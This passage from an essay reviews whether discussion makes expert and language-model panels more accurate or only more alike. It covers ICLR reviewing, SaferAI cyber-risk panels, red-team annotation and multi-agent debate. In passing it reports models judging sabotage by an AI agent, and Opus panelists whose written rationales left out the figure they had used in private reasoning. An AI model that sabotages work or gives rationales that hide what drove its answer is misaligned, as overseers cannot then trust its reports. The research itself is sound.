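A rating isn't quite a forecast, though. A reviewer may give a paper a 5 and promise a 6 if the authors run a missing experiment, in which case the paper itself has improved. The data also exclude withdrawn papers, most of which had low scores. There is some evidence that reviewers respond to rebuttals. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study of the 2024 and 2025 conferences in which reviewers raised 27% of the ratings that authors replied to and only 2.7% of the others. Authors may be more likely to reply when they think it could help.

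### Replaying the changes without new information

To find out how much agreement could rise if nobody learned anything, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the conference:

1. They gave each simulated paper a quality, and gave each reviewer a reading of that quality with a random error. They set the size of the errors to match the first-round ratings of 8,541 real papers from 2025.
2. They converted the readings into first-round ratings on ICLR's scale.
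3. For each rating, they picked a real review that had started with the same rating, at a similar distance from the other reviewers' average. They then gave the simulated rating that review's final value.
4. They selected the top 32% of papers by average score, before and after the changes, and checked how many belonged there, meaning that they were in the top 32% by quality.

The simulated reviewers' changes therefore looked like real ones, but they depended only on the first-round scores and not on anything new the reviewers had learned about the paper.

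| | First round | After the replay | Real final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two reviews | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Share of selected papers that belonged | 61.3% | 57.7% | unknown |

In the replay, agreement rose about three-fifths as much as it did in reality, but the selection got worse. The changes replaced about a fifth of the selected papers. Only 32.5% of the papers added belonged in the selection, compared with 49.5% of those removed. The replay for 2024 gave much the same result.

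For example, one paper has ratings of 3, 6 and 6 (average 5), and another gets the last available place with 5, 5 and 6 (average 5.33). After the discussion, the reviewer who gave the 3 raises it to 6. The first paper's reviewers now agree completely, and it takes the other paper's place. This would be an improvement if the rebuttal had corrected a mistake, but in the replay the 3 was as good a reading of the paper as either 6, so raising it threw away information.

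The replay shows that much of the rise in agreement could have happened without learning, but not that it did. Real reviewers read the rebuttals, and we can't tell from their scores what they learned from them. The replay also leaves about two-fifths of the rise unexplained. Because it changes each rating separately, it can't reproduce what happens when several reviewers are convinced by the same good reply or follow each other.

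"Quality" in the model means whatever independent reviewers tend to agree on, including any prejudices they share. So a paper that belonged on the list by this standard might still be bad.

### Two panels on the same question

A more direct test is to give the same items to two panels that don't communicate with each other. If discussion helps panelists judge the items more accurately, the two panels' ratings should move closer together. If it only makes panelists conform to one another, ratings will converge within each panel, but the gap between the panels will remain.

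NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, did this in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the rebuttals and discussion and 0.586 afterwards. Each correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so the rise could easily be chance. The committees made different recommendations on 23% of the papers, compared with about 35% if they had recommended the same share of papers at random. In the conference's first such experiment, in 2014, each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other did, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

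The 2021 result is the best evidence that discussion among reviewers adds little accuracy. However, Arbuzov and colleagues note that some authors put more effort into the rebuttal for whichever copy of their paper seemed likelier to be accepted. That would have increased disagreement between the two committees and could have hidden a real benefit from discussion.

SaferAI's pilot workshop on hacking exercises came close to repeating this design with AI risk, although that wasn't its purpose. Murray and colleagues split the cybersecurity experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable, and put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. Both groups saw the same material and estimated the criminals' chance of creating malware. The paper prints every estimate, from which it is easy to work out the group averages:

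| Time the fastest human team needed for the exercise | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.0% | 28.3% | 41.8% | 27.0% |
| 42 minutes | 43.0% | 41.5% | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 51.7% | 58.3% | 33.5% | 33.0% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70.0% | 71.7% | 37.5% | 38.0% |

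On the fourth exercise, Group A's answers ranged from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. Group B's two members started at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. Each group converged, but the gap between their averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. An organiser who had run only one group would have seen its members converge without learning that another group of similar experts would have settled on a very different number.

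Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were too tidy to be a good guide to real malware, which involves many connected problems. Before the fifth exercise, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about "is this a hard task" and more about whether it resembled a real network. A colleague's reasoning was already affecting that expert's first estimates, so the "before" estimates for the later exercises are not fully independent.

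Only three people in Group A and two in Group B answered the last three questions, so the gap may reflect who happened to be in each group. Murray and colleagues could have learned more by bringing the groups together at the end. If either group had changed its answers after hearing the other's argument, that would have been better evidence of persuasion than anything that happened inside either group.

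### Nine experts on ransomware

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to join SaferAI's later panel, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they estimated how AI at five levels of capability would change the number of attackers, the chance of completing each step of an attack and the damage. Following the IDEA protocol, each expert gave roughly 50 best guesses with ranges, then a second set after an online workshop.

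The paper's findings about this panel describe how the experts differed from each other, not how they changed between rounds. One finding that bears on how they handled disagreement is the correlation, calculated separately for each expert, between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. Someone who disagrees with eight peers should arguably be less certain than someone who agrees with them, which would make the correlation high. It averaged 0.38 across the experts, ranging from 0.08 to 0.80.

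The experts with low correlations may have been overconfident, or they may have rightly trusted evidence that the others lacked. Comparing the two rounds would help to show which. An expert who learned at the workshop that they were an outlier, and who had no special evidence, should have moved towards the others or widened their range.

Some individual answers are also hard to interpret. One expert gave the same estimate at all five levels of capability. They may have thought the exercises were irrelevant to that part of an attack, or they may have been tired of giving estimates.

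### Three psychiatrists

Evaluators can discuss their standards at length and still apply different ones. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists each rated the same 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems, working alone and using eight five-point scales. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed.

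The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything below 0.40 is poor by a common guideline. Agreement was lowest on whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear, where another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.20. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled, so a negative value means that the raters disagreed more than chance would predict. This can happen even if they don't rank the replies in opposite orders. If one rater always gives a 4 and another always gives a 2, they disagree every time, while shuffled scores would match about half the time.

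Psychiatrist C gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards to find out why they disagreed. C gave high marks only to replies that reminded the user they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A worried most about direct harm, B about whether a cold reply would put people off seeking help, and C about whether a reply suited the user's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from different clinical outlooks and that more training wouldn't remove it. They also point out that an average of such scores may not match anyone's judgment.

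On the scale about the chatbot's limits, at least, much of the disagreement seems to come from one rule that was left unsettled after the 90-minute session. Organisers could split the question in two, asking first whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, and then whether it should. The psychiatrists would probably agree on the first and could argue about the second. A missing rule can't explain all the disagreement, though, because they also disagreed more about replies to suicidal users than about replies to users with ADHD, even though psychiatrists have clearer safety guidelines for suicide.

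The study had no second round, so it doesn't show how the psychiatrists would have responded to each other's reasons. The 163 replies would be good material for testing this. The organisers could explain C's rule to A, then ask A to rate those replies again, mixed with some that did mention being an AI. If A lowered only the scores of replies that didn't mention it, A would have accepted C's reason. If A lowered all the scores a little, A would probably just be compromising with C.

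### Learning from an answer key

Some evaluator panels do measure improvement between rounds, by comparing reviewers with a reference answer. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, studied whether chatbots encourage people to hand over their coping and decisions to the machine. Three clinical experts wrote the scoring scheme and set the reference answers. Seven trained reviewers scored a set of chatbot replies, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and scored replies again. Badawi and colleagues measured each reviewer's progress like this:

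improvement = share of answers matching the experts in round 2 − share matching in round 1

Agreement with the experts is a better measure than agreement among the reviewers, because reviewers can't do well on it by converging on a wrong answer. The reviewers whom the team kept on matched the experts 78.8% of the time. But a reviewer who improves has learned what the experts wanted, including any mistakes they made, and that is weak evidence of how well the reviewer would weigh a colleague's argument when there is no answer key.

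Seeing the reference labels can also raise people's scores without teaching them much. *DeliChess* (2026) describes 12 candidates who trained to label conversations between people solving chess puzzles. They labelled 34 remarks, saw the reference labels, and revised their answers. Their agreement with the reference labels rose from 65.4% to 92.3%, but someone who copied every label would have scored 100%. According to the paper, the 92.3% figure measures how candidates responded to the reference labels and should not be treated as independent agreement.

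A fairer test would use items the reviewers hadn't seen. To find out what they learn from each other, organisers could have them discuss half of the items before anyone sees the answer key, then answer all the items again privately. If the answers to the discussed items move further towards the key than the answers to the other half, the discussion has helped.

### Red-teamers

Reviewers must also judge whether red-teamers' attacks worked, and they often disagree. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) found little agreement among the reviewers who judged its attacks.

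In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to use such disagreements. Their 225 red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations with a model. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale for whether the model had broken a particular rule, and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.50.

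Some annotators disagreed because they read the rules differently, for example on whether a stereotype in a fictional story counted as a violation. Others disagreed because of their own identity. When an attack was meant to produce hate speech about a particular group, annotators from that group judged that the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators. A discussion that brought everyone to a single answer would have hidden this difference.

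According to Weidinger and colleagues, the arbitrators usually weighed both annotators' explanations rather than just picking a side. But the annotators never rated the conversation again, and the arbitrators gave no rating before reading the explanations, so the data can't show whether the explanations changed anyone's mind. Asking arbitrators for a quick rating first would have taken little effort.

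No published study appears to record red-teamers' judgments of the same attacks before and after a discussion. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. They compared the instructions on thirteen points, including the participants' expertise, how they evaluated attacks and whether they worked at the same time, but not whether they changed their judgments after discussion. They also found that many reports leave out even the instructions, so some organisers may have recorded judgments before and after discussion without publishing them.

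To fill this gap, a red team would need to log the following for each attack:

1. **First judgment.** Before any discussion, each person privately records whether the attack broke a rule, how serious it was, the probability that it would work again, and why.
2. **Evidence.** The log lists which transcripts and test results each person had seen, so that organisers can spot shared evidence.
3. **Discussion.** The log records which scores and reasons people heard, in what order, and any change to the rules.
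4. **Second judgment.** Each person answers again privately and says what changed their mind, such as a new fact, a clearer rule, a slip they had made, or trust in a colleague.
5. **Repeat attempts.** Someone runs the attack again several times and records how often it works.

The team should also have people rate some attacks twice without discussing them, and send some to a second panel that never talks to the first.

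The repeat attempts would let red-teamers check their estimates the same day. Suppose a red-teamer thinks an attack has a 30% chance of working again, then raises that to 70% after a colleague explains why it worked. If the attack succeeds in 13 of 20 further attempts, the explanation probably improved the estimate. If it succeeds in only 4, the explanation moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Over a few hundred attacks, the team could find out whether discussion makes estimates more accurate or only brings them closer together. Repeated attempts can't show how serious an attack was or whether a fictional story should count, so the second panel would be a better check on those questions.

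## Panels made of language models

Because a language model can start afresh each time, researchers can put one question to the same panelist repeatedly and change a single input, such as a piece of evidence, the wording, or what the other panelists said. They can't do this with a human panelist, who would remember the earlier feedback.

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing the median forecast of four leading language models. Their median was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, compared with 2% from the institute's human experts. The models forecast separately, so these figures can't show whether they learn from each other. Several other studies let models exchange answers.

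### Scalable Delphi

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave every role in a Delphi study to a language model. Their panels usually have five members, which all run on the same model but have different personas. Each persona is a short description of an expert's background and way of thinking. The personas on the cybersecurity panel include a malware engineer, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

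The rounds follow the usual Delphi pattern, except that another language model mediates and writes the anonymous feedback. The researchers keep every prompt, answer and rationale, so they can trace each revision. Repeating SaferAI's pilot workshop on hacking exercises this way took five minutes and cost $1.69.

To test whether the estimates respond to evidence, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked a panel to predict it from the other agents' rates. They then removed the agents' names, the description of the tasks, or both. On one set of 40 tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was −0.22 with both removed and 0.97 with both included, and most of the improvement came from the names.

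The negative starting point probably arises because a panelist who sees only anonymous numbers will guess near their average, and that average is lower when the hidden number is high. The names also let a model use whatever it learned about those agents in training. But errors were roughly three to four times as large when the models had to recall the scores without seeing any others, so the models weren't just reproducing memorised scores.

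The panelists made these predictions in a single round, so the results show that estimates depend on the briefing, but not that panelists learn from each other. The results also don't show that estimates change by the right amount. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of sea-level rise with a few years of newer observations, one model's median forecasts fell by 11% to 28%. They don't claim that this was the right amount.

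Agreement with human panels was mixed. In the pilot workshop, the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5.0 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. On SaferAI's later ransomware study, both models were close to the human medians for most probabilities but not for counts. From a baseline of 10 attackers without AI, the human median estimate for the highest AI capability level was 30 attackers, while GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175.

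### Convergence within one model's panel

The ransomware study also works as a test of two panels that never communicate, each running on a different model. Personas running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before the feedback and 0.5 after. The same persona running on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. The feedback therefore removed about four-fifths of the disagreement within each panel but less than a tenth of the disagreement between them, which looks more like conformity than learning.

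One question shows how a panel can converge on a mistake. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay lose $550,000 on average. Panelists were meant to estimate how much AI would change the amount paid by those who pay. Four of the five Opus panelists instead started from the average over all victims, $165,000 (30% of $550,000). The fifth understood the question and answered $575,000.

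The mediator then reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher. That expert, the fifth panelist, dropped to $275,000 and wrote, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." In the GPT-5.1 panel, the one panelist who had read the question correctly kept that reading and suggested that the others had mixed up the two quantities. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, every panelist on both models gave a first estimate within 6% of $550,000. Rerunning a human panel would have meant reconvening people who remembered their first answers.

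### Debate as a random process

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether the discussion adds anything to a simple majority vote. They gave seven tests to five copies of each of two small models. The average scores were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
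| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Majority vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Majority vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

They explain this with a mathematical model that makes three assumptions:

1. Each panelist holds a number of points for every possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer equals that answer's share of the points. (Formally, the points are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the panelist draws its probabilities before answering.)
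2. After each round, a panelist adds one point to an answer for every panelist who gave it, including itself.
3. The panelists it hears from are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Copies of one model start out this way.

Suppose five panelists each start with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, which gives each a 60% chance of being right. Each panelist then adds one point for every answer the panel gives. On average, three of the five answers are right, which brings the total to 6 points out of 10, or 60% again. If all five are right, each panelist's chance rises to 80%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 30%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the chance stays at 60% however many rounds there are.

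A vote helps because independent errors partly cancel out. Before any debate, a majority of the five panelists will be right 68% of the time. After one round of debate, this falls to 67%, because the panelists have all moved in the same direction and are more likely to make the same mistake.

Choi and colleagues call the constant average a martingale, but the term means something different for a rational forecaster, whose probability for the true answer should still rise on average as they learn. In the earlier example, the panelist waiting for a hacking test starts at 10%, and if the AI model can break into the network, their estimate will average 25% after the test. In the debate model, the average probability of the true answer doesn't rise, so the panelists learn nothing on average.

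That conclusion follows largely from the second assumption. The theorem's panelists count answers and ignore reasons, so a good argument has no more influence than a bad one. They also treat each answer as new evidence, even when it only repeats what they heard in the previous round. Whether real models behave this way is an empirical question. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual models barely changed from round to round. That is consistent with the theorem, but also with a debate in which good arguments persuade some panelists and bad arguments persuade just as many.

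Relaxing the assumptions changes the result. When Choi and colleagues made panelists keep any correct answer they gave, the Qwen panel reached 82.9% after five rounds, but enforcing that rule requires an answer key. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has panelists state their confidence and give more weight to confident answers. If stated confidence matches how often panelists are right, the expected chance of a correct answer rises with each round. This method, combined with more varied starting answers, beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six tests.

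### Teams that don't follow their expert

Language models sometimes go by how many panel members hold a view, even when they have been told which member is the expert. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, asked teams of four models to rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon. One model, the expert, had NASA's reasoning about every item. After four rounds of discussion, the team's error was 79% larger than the expert's own. The team's error was 82% larger when the researchers told the team who the expert was.

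In one discussion, the expert model explained that a heating unit shouldn't move up the list because spacesuits already control temperature. Another model called the points valid but proposed moving the unit to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, while teams that deferred more to the expert did better. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. Compromising helped when one member tried to sabotage the ranking, because it diluted that member's influence too.

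The paper also reports losses of up to 41% on standard AI tests, but that figure compares each team with an ideal score that counts a question as correct if any member answers it correctly. On the hardest test, the ideal score was 47.5%, while the team scored 28% and the best single model 29%. When the researchers told the team which model was best for each question, it scored 36%, more than any member scored alone. The models could evidently defer to some extent, but most teams have no one to tell them which member to trust.

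### Medical panels that change their answers

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to audit 14,400 cases in which models playing medical specialists discussed a question. The panel contradicted its earlier conclusion in 18.5% of the cases where the audit could compare rounds. In one case, the coordinating model used the same blood-related finding to support one answer in the first round and a different one in the second.

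A language model that changes its answer without new evidence may be sensibly correcting an earlier misreading, or the change may be chance, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. The auditors only observed the discussions. They did not rerun the second round without the other specialists' comments, which would have shown how often the answer changed anyway.

The audit also found that panelists repeated their initial views in 98% of cases, but a single repetition was enough for a case to count, and repetition was reasonable when a panelist was right and the discussion had added nothing new. The auditing model also flagged too many failures. Medical experts who checked its work rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged.

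More worryingly, Zhu and colleagues judged that the model combining the specialists' views relied on a specialist's title instead of the clinical findings 35% of the time in the first round and 69% in the third. Some systems combine views only once, so the two figures cover different mixes of systems. But the rate also rose within a single system, from 42% to 72%.

### Human and model judges before and after debate

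In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing claims about little-known technologies. Judges chose the claim they thought was true, read the debate, and chose again. The five experiments with human judges involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic.

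Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. In a comparison group, where a single AI adviser argued for one claim, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate may well have taught people something, but these figures exaggerate how much. The judges in the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so more than half of their improvement could have come from abandoning wrong answers and guessing instead. After the debate, 53 of their 92 answers were correct, which isn't clearly better than chance.

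Results varied across the model judges. With no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These models were mostly right to begin with, so a persuasive case for the false claim could overturn more correct answers than it could among the human judges. When instructed to hold a true or false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and Sonnet 4 hardly changed. A model that sticks to an assigned belief may just be following instructions, which is different from a person refusing to give up their own opinion.

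Carro and colleagues also had some judges discuss the debate with each other. The human judges' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and was 62.2% after they discussed it. Any learning came from the debaters' arguments, since discussion with other judges produced no measurable gain.

In panels of three Sonnet 4 judges, those in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges who were correct changed their answer more often than those who were incorrect, even though correct judges were more confident.

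### Copies and mixed panels

Discussion has worked better among different models. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a chat room and asked them to agree on an answer. The agreed answer was more accurate than the average of their first answers on four kinds of task: counting disks in a jar, reviewing scientific papers, spotting sabotage by an AI agent and forecasting the football World Cup. On the jar task, models that saw only each other's numbers also improved, but less than those that talked.

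Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used larger models and 202 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Three models forecast each question, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. Both studies compared mixed groups with groups of copies, as did Carro and colleagues:

| Study and measure | Copies of one model | Different models |
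|---|---|---|
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, error on the jar task | no significant gain | 0.195 → 0.164 |
| Schneider and Schramm, forecasting error with shared information | 0.525 → 0.545 | 0.501 → 0.481 |
| Carro and colleagues, accuracy of seven judges | 50.9% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 64.3% |

Copies of a language model have the same training data and tend to make the same errors, so a second copy's answer is mostly what the first might have said on another try. Because this is an extreme case of shared evidence, an ideal panelist would hardly change its estimate after hearing from a copy of itself.

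The gains in mixed panels are less certain than they appear in the table. The improvement of about 4% that Schneider and Schramm found would no longer be significant after a standard correction for their four main tests. Giving the models extra facts didn't make their forecasts more accurate, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models pool information. Carro and colleagues gave their mixed panels demographic personas as well, which may have contributed to the difference.

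In the sabotage and World Cup tasks, the models' scores may also have improved just because their answers became more extreme. The researchers analysed only the transcripts that contained sabotage, where any rise in suspicion improves the score, and the favourites won 35 of the 44 football events. It is somewhat reassuring that the models' suspicion of harmless transcripts stayed low after discussion. A stricter test would be to make the average of the first answers more extreme and check whether discussion still beat it.

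### Why the studies disagree

Whether a panel counts as a success depends on what researchers compare it with. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared their panel with the average of its members' first answers and found a gain. Pappu and colleagues compared teams with their best member. By that standard, Barrera-Lemarchand's panel would have failed on three of its four tasks, because the best single model did better. That model was Google's on two of these tasks and Anthropic's on the other, so an organiser would have struggled to pick the right one in advance.

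The effect of debate also depends on the task. On arithmetic, a vote among five copies of Qwen scored 99% without debate and 76% after two rounds of debate, while one copy alone scored 81%. The copies seem to have made different mistakes, which a vote can correct unless debate spreads them. On questions about professional medicine, the vote scored 79.4% without debate and 80.5% with it. A vote can't help much if most of the copies have learned the same wrong fact.

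Panels also do worse when they have to agree. Three Sonnet 4 judges that had to reach consensus fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion, while judges that could keep their own answers stayed at about 50%. Organisers who want one number can let panelists disagree and combine the answers afterwards, as the IDEA protocol does.

### What carries over to human panels

A panel of human experts who trained in the same field and read the same papers may hold fewer independent opinions than it has members, even though the experts aren't copies of one another. The same problem affects the Forecasting Research Institute's four models, two of which come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four forecasters with unrelated sources.

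The language models' failure to follow an expert may carry over less well to human panels. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human teams matched their best member once they knew who it was. They suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, though they didn't test this. Human panelists have different reasons to change or keep their views, such as protecting their reputations.

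Written rationales are a poor guide to what caused a revision in either human or model panels. Lorenz and Fritz found that the human experts in the ransomware study mentioned the panel's average in only 0.6% of their rationales, although the spread of their answers fell by about a quarter. The two models mentioned it in roughly half of theirs. Even a model's detailed rationale can omit what mattered. The Opus panelists who misread the ransom question used the $165,000 figure in their private reasoning but didn't mention it in their written rationales.

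Models are also bad at predicting what their forecasts will depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each of 59 basketball games nine times from the same set of scouting reports. They asked it in advance which factual questions its forecasts would disagree on, then compared the forecasts in pairs to find the actual disagreements. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if shuffled at random. For one game, the model predicted disagreement about free throws, but its forecasts differed on how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game.

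These disagreements could have changed a forecast, but the comparison doesn't prove that they did. The result is still a reason for caution about the cruxes that human panelists name, because nobody can check those by asking a person for nine independent forecasts of the same event.

With a model panel, organisers can directly test the reason a panelist gives for changing a forecast. Suppose a panelist goes from 10% to 20% and credits an argument in the feedback. The organisers can delete that argument and rerun the second round 20 times. If the panelist still averages 20%, the argument probably wasn't the cause. They can then restore the argument and delete the panel's average instead, to see whether the panelist was following the majority. Lorenz and Fritz's procedure would allow this, although they removed evidence only from single-round predictions. In a human panel, organisers would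 have to show different versions of the feedback to randomly chosen groups, and few panels on AI risk have enough members for that.
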